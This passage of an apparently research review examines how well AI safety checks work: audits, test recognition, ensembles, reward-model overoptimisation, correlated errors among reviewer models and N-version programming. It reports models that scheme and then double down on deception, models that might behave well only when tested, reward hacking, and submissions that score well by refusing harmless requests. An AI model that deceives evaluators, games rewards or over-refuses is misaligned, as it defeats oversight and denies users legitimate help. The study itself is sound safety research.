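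Submissions could easily score well by refusing more requests. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents' top submission scored 48 but refused too many harmless requests to qualify. The best qualifying submission scored 22. Refusing harmless requests reduces coverage, as a unanimity rule also does.

Developers already know how to measure all ten problems. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a limitation, because the agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark. Each audit in the week-long run contained 548 conversations, so a failure that occurred in fewer than about one in 180 such conversations could easily be absent from an entire audit.

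### Models that recognise a test

A model could also misbehave only when it is not being tested, as Hubinger feared deceptive models would. It would then pass every benchmark and audit. Adversarial training could make this worse if the attacks are easy to tell apart from real use, because the model could learn to behave well whenever an input looks like an attack.

Questioning a model after it has schemed may not reveal the deception. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* quotes a finding about an early version of Claude Opus 4 by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception. After scheming, the model sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when asked follow-up questions.

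In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues guarded against models recognising that they were being tested. A judge rated each conversation from 1 (no sign that the model recognised a test) to 10 (the model said so unprompted and explained how it knew). They rejected any training method that significantly raised the average rating. The two open models they started from averaged 1.000 and 1.002, so they showed almost no visible recognition before this training.

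This check can catch a method that makes a model talk about being tested, but a model that recognised the audit and didn't mention it would receive a perfect score. The problem matters most in their final experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 had spent 60 hours working to improve scores on that same kind of audit, so the result is weak evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. Chen and colleagues propose turning newly discovered failures into realistic tests that a model would find hard to recognise. Trying such tests on a model built to misbehave only outside tests would be a good way to check whether they work.

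## Experiments with ensembles under distribution shift and optimisation pressure

Whether an ensemble's members disagree about an unfamiliar input depends largely on how their developers made them different and whether an attacker or optimiser is searching for inputs that fool them all.

### Building an ensemble and measuring disagreement

The simplest way to make the members differ is to change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Large models are usually pretrained on a huge general collection of text or images, then fine-tuned on a particular task. Members that differ only in their fine-tuning all start from the same pretrained model. Repeating the pretraining for each member makes them more diverse but takes far more compute.

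In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the modern version, deep ensembles, which average the predictions of networks trained from different random starts. By 2019, researchers had found that these ensembles often outperformed more complex Bayesian methods, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

Averaging an ensemble's predictions can hide disagreement among its members. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a pedestrian is ahead. If all five output 0.5, they all rate the image as ambiguous. If they output 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the average is still 0.5, but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.2 instead of zero. Developers can measure the variance on familiar inputs, find a threshold that only 1% of them exceed, and make the system abstain above it. This fixes the false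 alarm rate on familiar inputs but doesn't guarantee that the system will catch any particular share of unfamiliar ones.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of an ImageNet classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

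This variation makes disagreement useful as a warning of distribution shift. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. On average, any given pair of the 50 classifiers disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes. A system that tracked how often its members disagreed would soon detect such a shift.

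Agreement on a single image is much less reassuring. Two classifiers agreed on about 49% of ObjectNet images, but each was right on only about 26%, so they agreed on a wrong answer for at least 23% of the images, almost half of those they agreed on. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger classifier, which were right on 52% of ObjectNet images and disagreed on 25%, so two of these copies also agreed on a wrong answer for at least 23%. All 30 started from the same pretrained network, which may partly explain their shared errors.

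Ensembles do worst when a shortcut improves performance on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did help predict the diagnosis, so a model had to use it to get the best possible score. Retraining with another seed would most likely produce another model that relies on ink. An ensemble of such models could unanimously classify an unmarked cancer as harmless.

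### Abstention in practice

*Herds of Dumb Models*, by Mc Guire, Allende and Hernández, tested unanimous voting on familiar and unfamiliar images in a small experiment. It used 128 small networks with randomly chosen designs, each trained on a random fifth of the CIFAR-10 training data, and divided them into eight groups of 16. Each group could answer or abstain, and the system accepted a label only if all eight groups gave it.

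On 300 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, each group alone gave one to eight wrong answers. All eight together gave 134 right answers and no wrong ones, answering about 45% of the time. On 300 CIFAR-100 images, each group alone accepted 38 to 47, and all eight together accepted 15. Mc Guire and colleagues counted only four of these 15 as real mistakes, because the others mostly showed things, such as vehicles, that fit a CIFAR-10 class reasonably well. The results are promising but preliminary, because with 134 answers and no errors the true error rate could still be as high as 2.2%, and the published counts for the combined vote don't add up to 300.

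Other rules abstain only if the vote is too close. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) use a statistical test to check whether the leading label's advantage could be due to chance. Five models are too few for 95% confidence even if unanimous, because five tosses of a fair coin all come up the same 6.25% of the time. When the models split between two labels, at least nine of ten must agree, or at least 15 of 20.

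Black and colleagues tested the rule on seven data sets, mostly from medicine and finance. Ensembles of 20 models that differed only in their random seeds abstained on 1.4% to 3.6% of cases in six of the data sets and on 16.5% in the seventh. Separately drawn ensembles never gave conflicting answers to the same test case in any data set.

The guarantee covers only consistency, because the test identifies the answer that the training process gives most often, and that answer may be wrong. In the data set on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the ensembles of 20 abstained on 3.1% of patients, gave the right answer for 67.0% and gave the wrong answer for 29.9%. An ordinary vote that never abstained was wrong for 31.2%, so abstaining avoided only about one error in 24. A hospital that trained a second ensemble to check the first would have found no contradictions between them.

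### Training members to disagree

Developers can make disagreement part of the training objective instead of relying on random seeds to produce different models. In DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn introduced in 2022, one network has several output layers, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled training data. On a separate set of unlabelled inputs, training penalises the heads according to how much one head's answers reveal about another's.

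Suppose half of a car's labelled training images show a person on a zebra crossing and the other half show an empty road with no crossing. "Brake for a person" and "brake for a crossing" both fit every label. All the members of an ordinary ensemble might learn to look for the crossing, because broad white stripes are easy to detect. They would then all agree not to brake for a person who steps into the road anywhere else.

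Now suppose the unlabelled images come from streets where people and crossings appear independently, each in half the images. If both heads detect crossings, each head's output determines the other's, so they share one bit of information. If one head detects people and the other detects crossings, they share none. Training penalises shared information, so it favours heads that detect different features. A head that always output "brake" would also share no information, so a further penalty keeps each head's proportion of "brake" outputs close to that in the labelled data.

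A car that drives on only when neither head predicts that it should brake will now stop for a person away from a crossing, but it will also stop at every empty crossing. With DivDis, a developer can prevent these unnecessary stops by having somebody label a few of the images on which the heads disagree, then keeping only the head that gets them right. But the developer then loses the warning that disagreement provides, so it may be safer to keep both heads where a mistake would be catastrophic.

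The method works only if the unlabelled images separate the two features. If none of them shows a person away from a crossing or a crossing without a person, the two rules give the same answers on all the available data, and nothing in training makes the heads learn different rules. The method could therefore help with a shift that developers have already collected examples of, but not with a trigger that appears in none of their data. The batch algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues avoids this problem by looking for disagreement on the inputs it has to answer, though its guarantee requires the class to contain a correct classifier.

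### Averaging, majority and consensus in a driving filter

The same ensemble members can give very different results depending on how their outputs are combined. In *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, Tabbara and Sibai (2024) trained models to decide from camera images whether a car's next action is safe. The data came from simulated driving, and actions in the five frames before a collision counted as unsafe. The researchers trained 30 models, five for each combination of three training methods and two pretrained vision networks.

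Their "consensus" rule uses the output of two models if they agree, and otherwise takes a majority vote of the 30. In one version, the two models are specialists, one good at recognising safe actions and the other at recognising unsafe ones. In the second version, both models are about equally good at both tasks.

| Rule | Safe actions accepted | Unsafe actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of 30 models | 90.5% | 53.5% |
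| Majority of 30 models | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Consensus, two specialists | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| Consensus, two generalists | 77.6% | 75.8% |

The majority vote caught far more unsafe actions than the average. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that voting suppresses anomalous outputs, but part of the difference is probably just that the vote was stricter. Ten of the 30 models rejected most actions, safe or not. If all ten reject an action, it passes only if at least 16 of the other 20 accept it. An average with a stricter threshold might also have caught more unsafe actions, while rejecting more safe ones.

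The consensus rule mainly saves computation. With the generalists, it needed the full ensemble for only 22% of actions, compared with 59% for the specialists. The car may act even when the two models disagree, so the rule doesn't require unanimity. Requiring all 30 models to approve would have made the filter almost unusable here. One group of five models accepted only 28% of safe actions on average, and a unanimous vote can't accept more than its strictest member does.

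The ensembles still did slightly better than their average member in simulated towns that were not in the training data, but the advantage was smaller. For one training method, the majority vote's reduction in loss fell from 10.7% to 9.4%, and for another from 2.4% to 0.9%. The new towns had similar kinds of accident, so this was a mild shift. Even the majority vote missed 19% of unsafe actions, so none of these filters comes close to preventing catastrophes.

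### Reward models and a search for their mistakes

Nobody was trying to fool the ensemble in the driving test, but reward models face more optimisation pressure. A reward model scores answers by how much people would probably like them, and training a language model to earn high scores is in effect a search for answers that the reward model overrates. Best-of-n sampling applies similar pressure without changing the language model, by generating n answers and returning the one with the highest score.

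Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k that k reward models give an answer:

- the mean, (R₁ + … + R_k)/k
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the k scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

The table applies the rules to four invented answers, each scored by five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
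|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Excellent, but one model underrates it | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.68 |
| Bad, and fools one model | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | −1.25 |
| Bad, and fools all five | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

The mean gives the same score to the excellent answer and the one that fools a single model, and ranks both above the sound answer. The minimum and the variance penalty each rank the sound answer above both, so they avoid selecting the answer that fools a single model but also reject the excellent one. Because the minimum uses only the lowest score, it even ranks the excellent answer below the one that fools a single model. All three rules select the answer that fools every model.

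Coste and colleagues used a reward model with seven billion parameters as a substitute for human judgement. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on its preferences, and the models in each ensemble differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In some runs they reversed 25% of the preference labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. They then checked for overoptimisation, which occurs when the ensemble's score keeps rising while the large model's score falls.

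With best-of-n sampling, there was no overoptimisation when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or penalising variance, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. Taking the mean did lead to overoptimisation when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Ensembles of four or five models gave most of the benefit.

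Eisenstein and colleagues used human-labelled data in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less optimistic conclusion. For each task and model size, they pretrained five networks with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models with nearly equal accuracy. Yet two models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time.

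Ensembles were more useful when their members had different pretraining. In one test, reward models ranked summaries written by a language model, and a larger reward model then compared the top-ranked summary with an ordinary one. The top-ranked summary won 85.3% of comparisons when a single reward model did the ranking, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that had different pretraining. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less. The mean usually did about as well as any other, and the minimum was generally worse.

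However, reinforcement learning still exploited faults that the ensemble members shared. Eisenstein and colleagues examined five such faults, which persisted even when the members had different pretraining. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When summaries were rewarded for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer possible errors.

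They plotted these faults only for the mean. When each of the five members trained an assistant alone, lists reached 50% for only three of them, so a stricter rule might have limited the lists. But no rule can correct a fault that every member rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimisation drives the language model towards those regions.

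The two studies' results may differ partly because their data contain different kinds of error. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the wrong labels didn't give their reward models a consistent bias. People's preferences contain patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every ensemble member can learn and that training can then exaggerate.

Several later papers focus on reducing computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate uncertainty without running an ensemble. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches several heads to one shared network and takes the minimum of their outputs. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), another study found that ensembles built from small trainable additions to a shared network resist reward hacking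 better than separate heads do. Sharing most of a network reduces computation, but if Eisenstein and colleagues are right about pretraining, it also makes the members of an ensemble more likely to make the same mistakes. None of these papers appears to repeat the test with separately pretrained models.

### Unsupervised elicitation

A similar problem arises when developers want a model to report what is true on questions that people can't check. In March 2026 researchers working with Anthropic (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues) published *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Unsupervised elicitation is the attempt to get truthful answers from a model without using any correct labels. Some methods use a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a score for how likely a statement is to be true.

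They hoped ensembling would help because, even if a single probe detects something other than truth, a large collection might include some that detect truth. They combined 128 or 256 probes, choosing their directions either at random or by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. One weighting method, based on consensus, added probes one at a time and reversed a probe's answers if it disagreed with the ensemble so far on at least half the examples. Their other hope was to combine unsupervised methods with training on easy questions whose answers people know.

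They tested these methods against three challenges. In the first, the data contained a feature more prominent than truth. When the task was to judge whether political claims were factually correct, every method except the PCA ensembles gave answers that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. On online comments, the methods, including PCA ensembles, tended to detect toxicity even when the task was to detect sexual explicitness. Consensus weighting offers little protection here because, if most probes detect the wrong feature, it aligns the rest with them.

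The second challenge was unbalanced training data, which is what a developer looking for rare failures would usually have. The task was to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), measures success by the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. The only method to exceed 0.75 was a probe trained on easy labelled statements, which scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but 0.67 with one of eight billion.

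For the third challenge, the researchers mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the politics. Every method that did not use correct labels for the mixed data, including the ensembles, was about as confident on the politics as on the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues concluded that no technique was reliable across all three challenges. They also warned that developers might not notice such a failure until it became catastrophic, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to compare against.

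## How often separately built systems make the same mistake

For most of the ensembles in these experiments, a single team trained every member on the same data, often starting from the same pretrained network. Separately built systems ought to have more varied faults. A unanimity rule is useful only if those faults vary enough, and even a small shared component can remove most of the benefit.

### A small common cause

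If the three reviewers in the earlier example, which each miss 1% of bad outputs, made their mistakes independently, all three would miss the same bad output one time in a million. But if a tenth of each reviewer's misses had a common cause that made all three fail together, such as a false claim repeated across the web text they all learned from, that cause would be present in 0.1% of bad outputs. The remaining misses, still independent, would coincide in 0.009³ of cases, or about 0.7 in a million. All three would therefore miss about one bad output in a thousand, roughly a thousand times the independent rate.

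| Share of misses with a common cause | All three reviewers miss | All five reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When reviewers' mistakes have a non-negligible common cause, adding two more reviewers catches almost no additional bad outputs but still blocks more good ones. Developers would do better to look for the common cause.

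### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write programs from the same specification without consulting each other, and a voter compares the results. Predictions that this method would be very reliable depended on the programs failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

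Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students received 15 sample inputs for debugging, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separately written reference program.

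The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed.

The statistical test compares that count with the number expected if the programs failed independently. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none fails is then the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ), and the chance that exactly one fails can be calculated similarly. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail on the same input. At the observed failure rates, this should happen on about 127 of a million inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was 100 standard deviations higher, far too high for the programs to have failed independently.

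In a later analysis, Knight and Leveson found that a majority vote of three programs still failed about 19 times less often than a single program did on average. The gap between theory and practice is much larger for a unanimity rule. Their counts imply that three randomly chosen programs all failed on about 1.1 inputs in a million, roughly 7,000 times the rate of 1.6 in ten billion expected if failures were independent. A voter would catch some of these joint failures, because programs that fail on the same input can give different wrong outputs.

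Some of the programmers had made the same mistake in geometry. Others had made different mistakes that happened to matter on the same awkward inputs. Eckhardt and Lee had shown in 1985 why the second kind is to be expected. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. If two programmers work entirely separately, their programs both fail with probability

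E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the joint failure rate we would expect if failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so joint failures exceed the independent rate even when the programmers have only the problem in common. With three reviewers, suppose one bad output in 100 is so subtle that each reviewer misses it half the time, and each reviewer misses 0.5% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses about 1% of bad outputs overall, but all three miss about one in 800.

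Algirdas Avižienis, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and his colleagues objected that the experiment used students and a small problem, and that its development process and acceptance tests were too weak for a serious project. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had followed the method as its advocates described it, and that they had claimed only that independence cannot be assumed, not that multiple versions are useless. Their reply seems right. Better testing would have removed many of the faults and perhaps changed the size of the effect, but some inputs would still have been harder than others.

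### Shared errors among language models

Language models from different companies share some of their training text as well as a specification. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard.

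When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time; random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two HELM models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, their errors relative to human ratings were also highly correlated.

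The random baseline makes the models look somewhat more alike than they are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and even people answering independently would often choose the same one. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out how often that happens. If reviewers can only approve or reject, any two that miss the same bad output have made the same mistake. The relevant figure for a unanimity rule is therefore how likely the second reviewer is to miss an output that the first has missed.

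Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. In its simplest form it is

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of questions, being both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, then k is 0.5 and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions, more than five times the independent figure. The full measure, called CAPA, also treats different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of the probability each model gives to each option.

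They also had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after a correction for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A model used as a reviewer may therefore be most lenient towards errors like its own, which are the ones it most needs to reject.

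In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting helps when no program can check the answer. They asked five open models 335 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, common sense, expert subjects and future events, and drew 25 answers per question from each model. None of the five ways they tried to combine the 125 votes consistently beat a single answer. On the questions about future events, no method did better than chance.

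The results on expert questions were far worse than guessing, but there were only 35 of these questions. They came from *Humanity's Last Exam*, which was built from questions that leading models had failed, and this made shared errors more likely. The mathematics results don't have this problem. When several models got a question from a standard set wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time, although a mathematics problem has countless possible wrong answers.

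As a control, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. For some pairs of models, the correlation between their choices reached as high as 0.35 on a measure that discounts a shared bias toward one letter. Common factual knowledge can't explain why those models responded similarly to particular meaningless strings.

A unanimous vote can be wrong far less often than a majority vote on the same questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a unanimous vote could be wrong on at most 1.6%. This is a large improvement for a system that can pass disputed questions to a lawyer, but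 the error rate is still thousands of times too high for uses where an error would be catastrophic.

### Whether correlation rises with capability

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers and, where known, shared designs. Their fitted equation for HELM predicts 60% agreement on wrong answers for two models of average accuracy, and about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation above average. The corresponding increase on the Hugging Face data is smaller, from 40% to 45%.

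Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with CAPA. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on two sets of questions. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend does not seem to arise merely because strong models fail only on the hardest ones. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a different network design did not clearly reduce similarity.

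A newer paper, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), complicates the trend. It compared 12 models on common-sense questions with a misleading detail. The five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker open models, and Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. The paper measures similarity by dividing the number of shared failures by the number of questions that either model failed. If one model fails much less often than the other, this ratio is low even if all its failures are shared, so the measure may exaggerate how much a strong model's failures differ from those of other models.

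Error correlation has probably risen with capability on multiple-choice tests. But Kim's and Goel's studies date from the first half of 2025, and new measurements are needed to tell whether the trend holds for the latest models. A rise in correlation also doesn't mean that joint errors become more common. Two models that are each wrong on 30% of questions, independently, are both wrong on 9%. Two models that are wrong on exactly the same 5% are both wrong on only 5%, so that pair is safer, even though its second model adds no protection.

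### Unanimous errors in medicine

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and formed four ensembles of three models each. They measured synchronised failures, in which all three members of an ensemble choose the same wrong option, so a unanimity rule cannot catch the mistake.

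When the models answered from memory, synchronised failures occurred on an average of 5.9% of questions. If their errors were independent, models with the panel's average error rate of 26.5% would all be wrong on 1.9% of questions and would all choose the same wrong option on about 0.2%. The ensembles contained better models than the panel's average, so their expected rates under independence would be even lower.

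The failures clustered on a few questions, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula would predict. On one question, all 34 models were wrong, and 33 chose an option that a radiologist had labelled as likely to cause meaningful harm. Using more capable models did not obviously help either. The ensemble of the largest models had synchronised failures on 7.0% of questions, compared with 4.5% for the ensemble of medium-sized models, although that is a difference of only five questions.

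Giving every model the same retrieved reference material raised the average rate slightly, to 6.5%, and the rate for the largest models to 9.0%. Shared evidence can itself cause models to make the same mistake, but these changes are too small to show that it did so here. The rate fell to around 2% when clinicians supplied an explanation that supported the correct answer, along with one distracting sentence, but in practice this would require already knowing the answer.

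Repeated samples from a single model should be even more alike. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers per question from a model with eight billion parameters. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions (59% of the total), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong. These percentages are error rates among unanimous answers, whereas Wind and colleagues report synchronised failures as a share of all questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

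### Testing a consensus with counter-evidence

Wang and colleagues propose to challenge a unanimous answer before the system relies on it. The model writes search queries designed to contradict the consensus, a search engine retrieves documents, and the model uses them to answer eight more times. They hope the model can rebut the challenge when its answer rests on knowledge, but not when it rests on a misconception it has absorbed.

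Across three sets of questions, the challenge overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. This effect depended on the documents, since an instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of the 746 answers on its own. Most wrong answers were not overturned, so discarding the overturned answers at these rates would lower the error rate among the 746 only from 13.4% to about 11% or 12%.

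The full method also checks whether the eight written explanations support one another, and sets a threshold using a separate calibration batch of questions with known answers. With a permitted error rate of 15%, it answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. The guarantee holds only for new questions from the same distribution as the calibration batch. A malign model could also give the same harmful answer whatever the documents contained.

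### Repeated checking with regeneration

Much lower failure rates appear in Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model generates a response.
2. A panel of n checkers, all copies of one model whose answers vary at random, votes on whether the response is acceptable.
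3. If at least k checkers approve, the system returns the response. Otherwise it discards the response and goes back to step 1.

Their simpler estimate of the failure rate assumes that checkers approve every bad response with the same probability and every good response with a higher one. Let b be the share of generated responses that are bad, and let P_bad and P_good be the probabilities that a bad and a good response get at least k approvals. The share of returned responses that are bad is then

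b·P_bad / (b·P_bad + (1 − b)·P_good)

With a well-chosen k, the failure rate falls exponentially as n grows. In one task, GPT-4o-mini accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics problem 62 times out of 100 when a user pressed it to. Checkers approved 21% of bad responses and 73% of good ones. From these rates, Watts and Sokol estimate that the system could reach one failure in a trillion at 50 times the cost of an unchecked response. A more cautious estimate, which uses a separate approval rate for each sampled response, is 109 times.

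The experiments did not come near such rates. With six checkers, 15.6% of 1,000 returned answers were wrong in the mathematics task. In the other task, a customer-service bot had to keep a password secret, and 3.2% of the returned answers were unsafe. These results were close to the published predictions, but those predictions fit a threshold of three approvals, not the four that the paper states. With four, the simple formula gives 3.7% for the mathematics task and 0.35% for the password task.

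Watts and Sokol prove the exponential decline on the condition that some safe response has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one, which they acknowledge nobody can fully guarantee. Suppose checkers approve good responses 90% of the time but one rare kind of bad response 95% of the time. If all 20 checkers must approve, a good response passes 12% of the time and the rare bad one 36% of the time. The checking therefore triples the bad response's frequency relative to good ones, and a larger panel would increase it further.

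A sample of 62 bad responses from one mathematics problem can't rule this out. By the rule of three, a kind of response that never appeared in the sample could still make up nearly 5% of all bad responses. The one-in-a-trillion figure is therefore an extrapolation from the errors that checkers catch easily. The method looks useful for reducing common mistakes, where developers can measure the result, but a rare mistake that every checker approves would still get through.

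### Safeguards that fail for different reasons

If the checkers fail together because they share weaknesses, developers can combine methods that rely on different things. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the failures always coincide, the rate stays at 10%.

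Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail. These conditions include models becoming deceptive early in training and developers refusing to accept the loss of performance that safety requires. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though not all. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often the conditions occur.

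A less reliable safeguard can be the better addition if it fails independently of the existing one. If the existing safeguard fails 1% of the time, adding a second that also fails 1% of the time, but shares half its failures with the first, means both fail together about 0.5% of the time. Adding one that fails 10% of the time, but independently of the first, reduces that to 0.1%.

The same reasoning applies to combining adversarial training with unanimous voting. If one red team supplies the attacks for every member of an ensemble, any trigger it overlooks is missing from every member's training. Separate red teams would help, but none could construct a trigger containing the factors of RSA-2048. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends combining different kinds of check, such as human review, fixed rules and models with different training histories. A rule that limits a car to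 30 miles per hour in a village doesn't depend on recognising pedestrians, so it should still work when every vision model misses the same one.

### From benchmark questions to catastrophes

Benchmark results are good evidence against assuming that models make errors independently. They can also help a developer choose between candidate reviewers, since two models that fail on the same questions are a poor pair. It is harder to tell how much of the shared error comes from the models themselves. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, using measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. The paper notes that shared knowledge, the wording of the questions, or mistakes in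 the answer key could each produce this pattern.

Correlations between models' errors on benchmarks cannot be converted into a rate at which systems fail catastrophically together. The models in these studies got anywhere from a few per cent of questions to most of them wrong, while a tolerable catastrophe rate might be one in a million. Rare failures might be less correlated than common ones if each comes from a quirk of one training run, or more correlated if all the systems have learned the same response to the same unusual event.

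Malign failures weaken the connection further. A model that turns malign only when triggered still makes ordinary mistakes on a benchmark, so its error overlap with other models can't be used to tell whether they share the trigger. Malign models might also fail together on purpose, as in Hubinger's scenario.

Developers can get closer to the quantity they need by showing bad outputs to all the reviewers and recording what each one misses. For three reviewers A, B and C,

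P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A does) × P(C misses, given that A and B do)

If A misses 300 bad outputs and B catches all of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on B's miss rate for such outputs. If A misses 1% of bad outputs, collecting 300 misses takes about 30,000 bad outputs, which is feasible for some kinds of harm. The bound applies only to bad outputs like those in the test, so a developer still has to find out whether these include the dangerous ones.

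## What testing and deployment records show about very rare failures

Aircraft makers asked for failure rates of one in a billion long before neural networks became a safety concern. Their experience shows the limits of ordinary testing, and why some researchers now try to estimate the rates of failures they have never seen.

### Reliability that testing cannot confirm

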